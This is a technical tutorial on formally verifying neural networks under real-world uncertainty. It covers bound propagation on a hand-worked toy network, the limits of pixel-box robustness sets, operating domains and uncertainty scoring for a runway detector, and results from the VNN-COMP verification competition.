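# Formal Verification of Neural Networks under Real-World Uncertainty: Which Uncertainties to Include and How to Model Them

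## What a verifier proves and where uncertainty enters

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves over a whole range of inputs. Testing cannot cover a range that holds infinitely many inputs, because it runs the network on one input at a time. A verifier is the program that searches for the proof. It covers every input in the range together, such as every image within a given distance of a photograph or every position from which a second aircraft might approach. One of the field's standard test problems is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that take five numbers describing an encounter between two planes and output an advisory on which way to turn.

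Formal verification methods come from decades of work on computer chips and conventional software. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, say that a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. The property is hard to define for neural networks, because nobody can say mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that engineers have to settle for narrower properties, such as that a small change to a picture does not change its label, or that a robot never exceeds a speed limit. The environment is even harder to define. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables the model should contain.

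### The question and its three answers

Write f for the network, X for the uncertainty set (the inputs over which the proof must hold) and P for the property. The verification problem asks whether the following is true:

For every x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) expresses the property to be verified as a requirement that the output meet a postcondition whenever the input meets a precondition. A verifier run can end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

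A proof shows that P holds for every input in X, including inputs the network has never been run on, but it doesn't cover inputs outside X, even those just beyond its boundary.

A counterexample is an x in X for which P fails. It proves that P does not hold for every input in X, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on x. The deployed system may never receive that x, however, because X may include inputs that cannot occur in the real world.

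If the verifier times out, we cannot conclude whether the property holds. It may be true, or there may be a counterexample that the search had not reached.

Tools usually frame verification as a search for a counterexample. A query in the field's common query language describes the conditions a counterexample must meet, and the verifier either returns one or reports that none exists. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives this language a formal foundation.

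The annual competition for these tools indicates roughly how often each answer occurs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Entrants vote on which problems count, so this 94 per cent success rate applies to problems the field chose for itself. The same report includes a less selective run, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems about six image classifiers. It left 2,994 unresolved, about 5 per cent overall and 14 per cent for one of the six networks.

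### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 − h2

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The first layer is the same as in a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang. Suppose two sensors read x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, each reading may be off by up to 0.3, and the property is that y stays above 0. The uncertainty set is a rectangle, with x1 from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8. At the readings themselves, y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the property holds there.

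The cheapest way to cover the whole rectangle is to push ranges through the network one step at a time:

- x1 + x2 lies in [0.9, 2.1], and so does h1, since the sum is never negative.
- x1 − x2 lies in [−0.1, 1.1], so h2 lies in [0, 1.1].
- y is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and at most 2.1 − 0 = 2.1.

The range [−0.2, 2.1] includes negative numbers, so it neither proves nor refutes the property. An output of −0.2 would require h1 to be at its lowest, which happens only at x1 = 0.7, and h2 to be at its highest, which happens only at x1 = 1.3. No input can satisfy both conditions, but the calculation includes this case because it treats h1 and h2 as independent when both depend on the same x1.

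Two changes repair it: splitting the problem according to whether x1 exceeds x2, which determines what the second ReLU does, and keeping h1 and h2 as formulas in x1 and x2 instead of immediately turning them into ranges.

If x1 is at least x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. The x1 terms cancel, and y runs from 0.4 to 1.6. If x1 is below x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2. This can happen only when both inputs lie between 0.7 and 0.8, so y lies between 1.4 and 1.6. Together, the two cases give the true range, [0.4, 1.6], which proves the property. Splitting into cases is not enough without the cancellation, because plain ranges still give a lower bound of −0.2 when x1 is at least x2.

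### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Verifiers automate both repairs. Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on each layer's output from limits on its input. The simplest version is the range arithmetic above, usually called interval bounds. Better tools use linear formulas instead of ranges. When a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, they enclose its bent graph between two straight lines, which keeps the formulas tied to the network's inputs but makes the limits slightly looser.

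In the toy network only h2 needs this treatment. Its input runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph gives

h2 ≤ (11/12)·(x1 − x2) + 11/120.

Substituting that into y = h1 − h2 gives y ≥ (1/12)·x1 + (23/12)·x2 − 11/120, which has a minimum of 0.35 at x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.2. Since h2 is at least x1 − x2, y is at most 2·x2, which is at most 1.6. The resulting interval, [0.35, 1.6], is enough to prove without any splitting that y stays above 0.

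If the property is stricter, say y above 0.38, the bound of 0.35 is too low to prove it, and the point that gives this bound, (0.7, 0.2), becomes a candidate counterexample. Running the network there gives y = 0.4, so this is a false alarm, caused by the slack in the straight line. The verifier then uses branch and bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop that starts by computing a bound. If the bound is high enough, the property is proved for that case. Otherwise, the verifier tests the candidate counterexample on the real network and stops if it is genuine. If it is not, the verifier splits the case in two and repeats the process on each half. Here, one split on whether x1 exceeds x2 gives lower bounds of 0.4 and 1.4, which prove the property for both halves. If the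 property had been y above 0.5, (0.7, 0.2) would have been a genuine counterexample and the search would have ended at once.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of x1 at 1.0 and runs plain interval bounds on each half, y is at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the lower half and at least 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 in the upper half. This proves the original property without any algebra. Cutting the range of x2 instead doesn't help, because the half with the smaller x2 still gives a lower bound of −0.2. A good deal of research goes into choosing where to cut.

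| Method on the toy network | Range obtained for y | Proves y > 0 | Proves y > 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [−0.2, 2.1] | no | no |
| Interval bounds, x1 cut in half | [0.1, 1.9] | yes | no |
| Straight-line bounds | [0.35, 1.6] | yes | no |
| Split on x1 against x2, formulas kept | [0.4, 1.6] | yes | yes |

The methods in the table are sound because every range they compute contains the true one. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, though it may fail to prove a true one. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property. Straight-line bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the failure at 0.38 shows.

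Splitting on ReLUs yields completeness because a network whose ReLUs are all fixed is a linear function, on which the bounds are exact. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also get exact results by giving each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and solving the whole problem with a general-purpose solver. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting on smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid tightens the bounds but no longer guarantees an answer. Completeness guarantees an answer only given unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues remark that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the questions.

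Soundness matters more to anyone who relies on the result, and it is harder to check from outside. Running the network once can confirm a counterexample, but most tools provide no comparable way to check their proofs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when a search over sampled inputs finds no violation, and its author calls these answers unsound. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect or unsupported answers for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Their count combines false proofs with faulty counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many guarantees were wrong, but it is reason enough not to assume that a tool is sound just because its underlying method has been proved sound.

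### What splitting costs

If the uncertainty set has d parameters and the verifier splits the range of each into k pieces, it creates k^d boxes, one for each combination of pieces. Three parameters with ten pieces each give 1,000 boxes, which is easy to handle, but six give a million. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and splitting the range of each in half would give 2^3072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

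Splitting the inputs therefore suits problems with only a few of them, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) found it highly effective there. For images, verifiers split on ReLUs. The worst case is still exponential, since N ReLUs allow up to 2 to the power N on-off patterns, but most of these never arise. In the toy network, x1 + x2 cannot drop below 0.9, so the first ReLU is always on and only the second needs a split. Tjeng and colleagues credit much of their verifier's speed to the large share of ReLUs that stay on, or stay off, over the whole uncertainty set. That share tends to shrink as the set grows, so including more uncertainty makes a property harder to prove even when it is still true. If each sensor could be off by 0.8 instead of 0.3, for example, x1 + x2 could reach −0.1 and the first ReLU would need splitting as well.

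### From the world to the action

The toy proof establishes that if the inputs lie in the rectangle, the score is above 0. A claim about a working machine has to cover a longer chain of events. A sensor turns a scene, say a pedestrian at some distance in some light, into numbers. The network turns the numbers into a score, and a processor carries out the arithmetic. The system then brakes or steers based on the score, which changes the scene that the sensor records next.

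Uncertainty enters at every link. In the world, the weather, the light, and the appearance and position of whatever the system must recognise all vary. Sensor uncertainty includes noise, blur, dirt and misalignment, and the 0.3 in the toy example is of this kind. The network's weights are fixed once training ends, but engineers often compress them before deployment, which might change the −1 that multiplies h2 to −0.98. The processor also rounds its calculations, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that a theoretically sound verifier might not cover every output of the deployed network. At the last link, the effect of a command is uncertain because, for example, a car takes longer to stop on a wet road than on a dry one.

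The links also interact. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the sources of perception failure into the perceiving system, its environment and its target, then traces how they combine. For example, glare requires both a low sun and a lens pointing towards it, and it does harm only if it hides something that matters. An uncertainty set that varies the sun and the camera only one at a time could miss the combination that blinds the car's camera.

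Some uncertainties cannbe expressed as a set of inputs. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) identifies seven sources of uncertainty in learned perception. A proof can in principle cover some of them, such as distance, occlusion and sensor properties. Others concern the concept itself, such as whether everyone on the project means the same thing by "pedestrian" and whether the people who labelled the training images agreed with one another. These affect the property being verified. If it is unclear whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, widening X will not help, because there is no agreed answer to check the output against.

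For the uncertainties that do fit, it helps to separate variation that recurs from ignorance of a fixed fact. Electronic noise differs in every frame, while the angle at which a mechanic mounted the camera stays the same but isn't known exactly. Czarnecki and Salay adopt from measurement science the rule that one must assess both random and systematic effects. For a single decision, a verifier can represent both by the same interval, such as x1 between 0.7 and 1.3. The difference matters over many decisions. Averaging a hundred readings shrinks independent noise but leaves a constant offset of 0.3 unchanged, so a proof about the averaged reading must still allow for the full offset. However, a technician can measure an offset once and largely remove it, which isn't possible for the next frame's noise.

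A set of possible values, such as the rectangle in the toy example, also differs from a probability distribution because it doesn't specify how likely the values are. Under the stricter property that y stays above 0.5, the verifier returns "false" with a counterexample. The failures occupy the strip where x2 is at most 0.25, which is one twelfth of the rectangle. If the errors were spread evenly over the rectangle, the network would fail about 8 per cent of the time; if they clustered near zero, it would fail far less often. An engineer might want these failure rates, but calculating them requires a distribution that has to be justified, while the proof over the set requires only the rectangle's limits.

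### The pixel box and its basic defect

Most research on image networks has used one uncertainty set, the pixel box. It contains all images in which each pixel value is within a fixed amount ε of its value in a given photograph. The mathematical term is an l-infinity ball of radius ε.

Researchers had good reasons to choose the pixel box. Interest in verification grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer. Albarghouthi calls robustness to small changes the most-studied property because it is generic, meaning that one can state it for any classifier without knowing the classifier's purpose. A pixel box is also about the easiest set to give a solver. Tjeng and colleagues write it as a pair of linear inequalities per pixel, and interval bounds start from the same ranges. It is also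 a fairly good model of an attacker who can edit pixels at will. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accepts norm-bounded sets (pixel boxes and their relatives) for modeling such an attacker, but objects to them as a description of the conditions a deployed system will meet.

The boxes in use are small. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the usual values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255, about 1 and 3 per cent of the range from black to white. With wider boxes, fewer images can be verified. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks of one design, trained separately for each radius. The label was proved correct and stable for 66 per cent of test images at the smaller radius and 35 per cent at the larger.

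Nightfall is a far bigger change. If black is 0 and white is 1, a patch of sky might fall from 0.9 by day to 0.1 at night, so a pixel box around the daytime photograph needs an ε of at least 0.8 to include the night image. But a box with ε = 0.5 is already too large to be useful. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the box around any photograph contains the same blank grey image. If a network gives a stop sign and an empty road different labels, it cannot keep its label constant over both of their boxes, because it gives the grey image only one label. The verifier will correctly return a counterexample for at least one of the boxes, but that counterexample is not evidence about driving at night.

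The pixels in a box vary independently, whereas dusk darkens neighbouring pixels together, in a pattern that a few physical quantities largely determine. The box therefore also contains images in which one pixel brightens while the next one darkens. At a large ε, these include static and the outlines of objects that were never there, which no camera pointed at that road could record. Seshia and colleagues describe the general problem that a model of the environment produces many spurious bug reports when it allows behaviour that cannot occur in the environment.

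Using a different distance measure does not solve this problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses ordinary Euclidean distance between images and shows two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One is at distance 24.3 from the original and looks almost identical to it, while the other is at distance 23.2 and no longer contains the tennis ball. Any region containing every image within a fixed distance of the original will therefore include the image whose label should change if it includes the harmless one.

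Describing the change by its cause does help. With a parameter box, the verifier checks ranges of a few physical quantities, such as the brightness of the light, and these determine the pixels. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) did this by placing extra layers in front of the network to turn the chosen quantity into an image. Its guarantees covered changes around 100 to 1,000 times larger than the same verifiers could certify after converting those changes into pixel distances.

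## Choosing which uncertainties to include

A parameter box covers only the quantities someone chose to list. If an engineer leaves out fog, the proof does not cover fog, but if the list is too long, no verifier can finish. A workable procedure is to write down the conditions in which the system should operate, list what could vary between the scene and the system's action, estimate how many failures each item would cause, and then decide what the proof will cover. A runway detector, which finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft's camera, is a convenient example because two research groups have published its operating conditions as numbers.

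### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which it should work. The idea began with automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it to machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's definition, which covers the conditions for which designers built a component, "including but not limited to environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions". The paper adds that safety authorities recommend collecting training data to represent a domain specified in advance. Because the definition gives only kinds of conditions, the engineer has to set the range for each.

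Dario and colleagues give ranges for a runway detector, and *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives different ranges for the same task.

| Quantity | Dario and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 150 m to 5.6 km | 280 m to 6 km |
| Angle to the side of the centreline | ±4° | ±3° |
| Descent path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
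| Roll | ±10° | ±30° far out, ±10° close in |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24° far out, ±18.5° close in |
| Runways at the airport | one relevant runway | one or several |
| Weather | clear daylight | optimal |

A proof over the first domain would not cover a yaw of 15°, which is out of bounds there but counts as normal operation in the second. The row on runways changed because the earlier version of the LARD dataset had left out airports with two or more runways, which handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic.

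Both domains exclude bad weather, mainly because of limits in the tools used to generate images. Dario and colleagues defined theirs partly by what their image generator could produce. Bougacha and colleagues kept the restriction because some of their image sources cannot simulate night or bad weather, and they wanted to compare the sources. This is sensible for a dataset, but an engineer who reuses such a domain in a proof limits the proof to conditions the image software can simulate.

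A person or device also has to enforce each exclusion. In the experiment by Dario and colleagues, a monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges and rejects pictures taken outside them. It has no weather data, so it cannot enforce the rule about clear daylight. If nobody can name the person or device that stops the detector from running in fog, fog belongs on the list of candidates even if the written domain excludes it.

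The domain also needs a margin at its edge. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates land in slightly different places in different simulators, enough to push a borderline approach outside the limits. They therefore defined a band around the domain, extending to twice the permitted ranges. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the band, while one also trained on runways in the band found 7,808. The first detector's performance drops close to the boundary, where an error in measuring the aircraft's position matters most. If the limit is 3° and the navigation system can be wrong by 0.5°, the proof should extend to 3.5°.

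### Candidates along the landing chain

In the design that Bougacha and colleagues describe, a detector draws a box around the runway, software crops the picture to that box, a second stage marks the runway's corners, and a geometric calculation turns the corners into the aircraft's position. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), the later stages need a box that contains the whole runway but is small enough that resizing the crop does not introduce errors. The property therefore needs both requirements, because a detector that always returned the entire picture would satisfy the first.

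Going along the chain link by link produces candidates such as these:

- In the world: the aircraft's position and attitude, fog, low sun, worn or repainted markings, a parallel runway.
- In the camera: defocus, electronic noise, a slightly wrong mounting angle, drops or dirt on the window in front of the lens.
- In the computer: compressed weights and rounding.
- After the detector: the choice among several boxes, and the stored coordinates of the runway.

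The last group is easy to miss when considering only images. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a landing system that keeps the candidate with the highest confidence score, so it could select a parallel runway by mistake. The system then pairs the image points with runway coordinates, which can also be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners whose positions were usually a few metres out, and sometimes more after the markings were repainted. With such errors, the system would compute the wrong position even if its detector were perfect. No uncertainty set made of images includes this error, so a proof about the computed position has to account for it separately.

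Candidates with similar effects may still need to be kept separate. Fog and defocus both soften edges, for example, but a technician can refocus a lens and cannot remove fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, separates such corruptions because they can arise at different stages of image capture and need different remedies.

### Scoring the candidates

Three of the four scores are numbers. Let f be how many approaches in 10,000 involve the condition, p the share of those in which the condition makes the detector break the property, and u the share of those failures that no other safeguard catches. Then

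f × p × u = expected uncaught failures per 10,000 approaches.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as harm multiplied by probability. The harm is the same in every row, a box that cuts off part of the runway in at least one picture, so the risks differ only by probability.

The fourth score measures whether anyone can encode the condition for a verifier. It isn't part of the product, because not having a formula doesn't make a condition less dangerous.

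The numbers below are illustrative. They describe an imagined operator who flies in daylight and in light fog.

| Candidate | f | p | u | Uncaught failures | Can a verifier take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops or dirt on the window | 200 | 30% | 50% | 30 | poorly |
| Defocus | 50 | 40% | 50% | 10 | yes |
| Light fog | 300 | 20% | 10% | 6 | yes, approximately |
| Repainted or worn markings | 100 | 10% | 40% | 4 | no |
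| Position and attitude | 10,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 2 | yes, with a model of the camera |
| Electronic noise | 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.5 | yes |
| Rounding | 10,000 | 0.001% | 100% | 0.1 | yes |

The two candidates at the bottom are the easiest to encode, so a team that started with what its verifier accepts would choose them first and leave almost all of the expected failures unaddressed. The top candidate is poorly suited to proof, and the sensible response is to test with real drops and dirt, add a detector for a blocked window, or fit a wiper.

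That leaves defocus, fog, and position and attitude for the proof, which are still too many to verify together. Position and attitude take six parameters, and blur and fog add one each, for a total of eight. If each parameter's range must be split into ten pieces, the verifier must check 100 million boxes. The team could instead verify smaller combinations that have a plausible mechanism, such as fog with distance, since fog hides a far runway before a near one. The proof won't cover the combinations the team skips, so its record should list them.

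The ranking should also be robust to uncertainty in its inputs. If a blocked-window detector caught 95 per cent of the failures from drops and dirt instead of half, the top score would fall from 30 to 3, below the scores for both defocus and fog. Spending a week measuring that detection rate might be more useful than spending a month improving the blur model.

### Evidence for how far a condition moves the output

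Researchers commonly estimate p by simulating a condition on clean pictures, as the older benchmark ImageNet-C did, and counting the extra errors. Recent results give different rankings.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared driving detectors in several conditions. Night consistently lowered scores the most, by 52.76 per cent for one model. Rain lowered them by 19 to 35 per cent depending on the model, snow by 16 to 24 per cent, and fog by little or nothing. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open video models on questions about corrupted clips, and night was the mildest of its driving conditions. Accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points at night, 8.7 in fog, 8.9 in rain and 9.5 in snow. Answering a question about a scene is a different task from drawing a tight box around an object, and the night footage may not be equally dark in the two studies. Whatever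 explains the difference, a runway team cannot copy p from a driving study.

One result in *GRAPE-Bench* is much more uniform. Of its twelve corruptions, blocked glass caused the largest loss for all 23 models, and defocus caused the second largest for 22 of them. Both are faults at the camera, so a team that considers only weather conditions would leave them out.

Fog shows why a score needs a stated severity. It barely affected the driving detectors, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that the thickest of ten simulated fog levels cut a drone detector's score by 96 per cent. Much of the loss came in light to moderate fog. The detector stops being reliable within a narrow range of fog levels. A test that compared only "clear" with "foggy" would not show how narrow that range is, and an uncertainty set could end just below or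 just above it. Training on foggy pictures improved the detector's score at every fog level but lowered it by 9.1 per cent in clear skies, and the score still collapsed in extreme fog. p is therefore specific to one trained network, and the team has to estimate it again after retraining.

A large measured drop in performance may not show which uncertainty to encode. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures, and simulated low light reduced their recall, the share of people found, to zero. The simulation reduced the light, added noise and shifted the colours towards blue, and the benchmark does not establish which of these was responsible. If darkness was the cause, a proof may need only one brightness parameter, but if noise was the cause, the input set must let every pixel vary independently, which makes it far harder to cover.

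*AegisBench* also applies its corruptions one at a time, although a flood at night combines several, and it does not base its severity levels on field measurements. *CrowdCC* does more to match real conditions, adjusting its synthetic rain and snow until selected appearance statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real pictures. This range is reasonable for estimating a typical effect, but it would be too narrow for an uncertainty set because a fifth of real rainy pictures fall outside it on any one statistic.

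The source of the images also matters. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on images from five simulators and virtual globes, separately and together. The detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while the one trained on every source performed best on average. If changing the renderer can make a detector perform poorly, an estimate of p from a single renderer depends partly on which renderer was used.

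### Using the verifier to measure sensitivity

A verifier can also estimate how sensitive a network is to each input. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu vary one input at a time and search for the smallest change, δ, that alters the network's answer. A smaller δ means the network is more sensitive to that input. The verifier also proves that no smaller change to that input alters the answer, which testing on a sample of corrupted pictures cannot do.

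In the toy network from the previous section, the readings are x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, and the property is that y stays above 0. With x1 fixed at 1, y equals 2·x2 for x2 just below 0.5, so the property fails once x2 has dropped by 0.5. With x2 fixed at 0.5, y stays at 1 until x1 falls below 0.5 and then declines as x1 + 0.5, reaching 0 only when x1 has dropped by 1.5. Raising either reading never breaks the property. For this reason, Grese and Pasareanu recommend searching upwards and downwards separately.

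Dividing each sensor's possible error by its margin δ makes the two sensors comparable. Both may be off by 0.3, so the ratio is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 for the first and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the second. A ratio of 1 or more would mean that the sensor's error could break the property on its own. The second sensor's error takes up three times as large a share of its margin, so money for a better sensor should go toward replacing the second.

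The method examines one input at a time, so two errors with safe ratios may still cause a failure together. The ratios also apply only near one set of readings and would be different for x1 = 0.4. For images, engineers should vary a physical quantity such as blur width, because they learn very little from a detector's sensitivity to a single pixel.

### Evidence for what other safeguards catch

Dario and colleagues sort runtime safeguards by what they check. One kind checks operating conditions, such as position and attitude. Another checks whether the picture resembles the training data; theirs measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects a picture if any of the four is extreme. A third checks whether the network's internal activity differs from its activity when it was right. They score each monitor by the dangerous pictures it lets through, which they call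 residual hazard, and by the safe pictures it wrongly rejects. Residual hazard leads to an estimate of u. The wrong rejections show how far a low u depends on rejecting safe pictures, since a monitor that rejected every picture would have no residual hazard.

A safeguard that works very well against one candidate uncertainty may not work at all against another. To test their monitors, Dario and colleagues added noise, fog, blur and brightness changes to 2,212 pictures and left the recorded aircraft positions unchanged. The position monitor could not detect any of these corruptions, so on its own it would leave u at 100 per cent for each. Other safeguards check the system's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation to detect and reject faulty outputs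 while the system is running.

When estimating u, it is dangerous to count on a safeguard that will be unavailable when the detector is needed. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) presents vision-based landing as a complement to radio landing aids that does not depend on their ground transmitters or directly on satellite navigation. When those systems work, they can reveal errors in the camera-based estimate. But *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* describes the camera as a backup for when GPS or the landing aids are degraded or unavailable. The cross-check is then lost, as is any position monitor that relies on GPS. The team should estimate u both with and without satellite navigation, and use the estimate without it for any proof about the backup role.

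### What researchers verify

The annual verification competition gives a fair picture of what the field works on. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks, containing 3,618 problems, and ranked thirteen tools. The table takes the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list and groups them by kind of uncertainty. "Inputs" counts the values that go into the verification problem, and the last column gives the share of problems that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled.

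| What varies | Benchmarks | Problems | Inputs | Network parameters | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, independently | 8 | 975 | 784 to 150,528 | 68,000 to 138 million | 79% |
| Camera position, or the settings of a learned image generator | 4 | 253 | 4 to 5,376 | 203,000 to 68 million | 99% |
| Physical state, sensor readings or power demand | 5 | 409 | 2 to 800 | 275 to 680,000 | over 99% |
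| Wording of a sentence | 1 | 1,080 | 30 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Inputs to databases and video streaming | 1 | 194 | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | 100% |
| Artificial or modified problems for testing verifiers | 4 | 312 | 2 to 12,000 | 100 to 67 million | over 99% |
| No published description | 7 | 395 | 2 to 1.2 million, where listed | 100,000 to 1.8 million, where listed | 100% |

The first two rows cover 1,228 image problems, of which 79 per cent use pixel boxes. No benchmark with a description has fog density, rain or blur width as a parameter. The closest benchmarks put a learned image generator in front of the network and set ranges on the generator's internal settings. These settings represent changes in the surroundings but are not labelled as specific conditions.

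Where a benchmark does use a physical quantity, the range can be tiny. MetaRoom, which tests object recognition by indoor robots, moves the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns it by about 0.00025°. The narrower of the two runway domains allows a yaw of ±10°, 40,000 times as much. Scale is also a problem, because the one object detector with a description takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, while a LARD 2.0 image has about 3.1 million. The detector's property requires only that at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence, which is weaker than requiring a box to contain the whole runway. The competition also examines networks by themselves, and systems whose outputs affect their next inputs belong to a sister event, as Sasaki and co-authors explain in its 2026 report.

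The winner left 209 problems in the main track unsettled, and 205 of them have pixel boxes. This fits the earlier point that a few physical parameters are easier to search than thousands of pixels. But the count overstates the difference, because several pixel benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already prove, and MetaRoom's tiny ranges make its problems easy.

Verification tools are improving quickly. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. PyRAT followed with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. If an AI agent can write a near-winning verifier in two months, a shortage of verification software is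 becoming a weaker reason to leave out an uncertainty. But choosing the uncertainties and their ranges still requires knowledge of the runway, the camera and the aircraft.

A high score on one benchmark can also be hard to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. These results don't show whether ACT scored higher because of a better method or a bug.

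### Pixel attacks or natural variation first

Researchers disagree about where a team with limited time should start. The argument for starting with worst-case pixel attacks is that a proof covering all changes of up to ε per pixel also covers dust, electronic noise or unusual lighting that stays within that limit, without anyone having to model them. Sets built from physical causes lack this advantage. If a fog formula is wrong, for example, the proof is correct for the images the formula produces but may not hold for images of real fog.

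The opposing view is that natural changes cause most failures and fall outside the box of allowed pixel perturbations. The National Academies consider pixel robustness useful against malicious threats, but say that in most safety applications, real-world shifts such as a change in the weather are more relevant and often cannot be described as simple image perturbations. They suggest learning these changes with a generative model and verifying the network over the changes it represents.

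The inclusion argument is valid, so whether a pixel proof covers a disturbance depends on how much the disturbance changes each pixel. The larger of the usual radii, 8/255, is about 0.03. Electronic noise that never exceeds 0.01 fits within it, but a 5 per cent increase in brightness does not, because it takes a pixel at 0.8 to 0.84. Movement can change pixels far more. LARD 2.0 pictures are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, so a yaw of about 0.06° shifts the centre of the picture by one pixel. Where white paint at 0.9 meets asphalt at 0.3, that shift changes a pixel by 0.6, about twenty times the radius. The pixel proof therefore covers almost none of the yaw that either runway domain permits.

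The claim that natural variation causes *most* failures has weaker support than its advocates suggest. The corruption studies measure p, how much a condition reduces accuracy once it is present, but they do not count failures in service. Converting p into a share of failures also requires f and u.

In an attack, f depends on the attacker, not the environment. An attacker who knows a weakness can trigger it every time, so averaging over past flights would understate the risk. Malware authors, for example, alter their files to get past classifiers, so a team verifying such a classifier should start with the worst change an attacker can make, though a pixel box may not describe the attacker's real options. For a runway camera, the team should start with natural variation, because every landing brings a new position, attitude and light, while editing the pixels at will would require access to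 the image data on board. The team should then add a thin pixel box around each generated image to cover noise and the image model's small errors.

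## Sensor noise, bias and missing readings

In the toy network, each of two sensor readings could be off by up to 0.3. On a real project, an engineer has to get that limit from the manufacturer's datasheet or from measured errors, and decide whether the errors can vary independently. This decision can matter as much as the limit. With the same 0.3 limit, one property of the toy network is false if the errors are independent and true if both sensors always have the same error.

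### From a datasheet to a width

Suppose the toy network's inputs are distances from two range sensors on the same bracket. The figures below are illustrative, and each has to become a limit that holds under every condition the proof should cover.

| Source of error | Known figure | Conditions of use | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset left after calibration | at most 0.08 | any | 0.08 |
| Drift | at most 0.03 a year | recalibration every two years | 0.06 |
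| Temperature | at most 0.002 per °C | within 20 °C of the calibration temperature | 0.04 |
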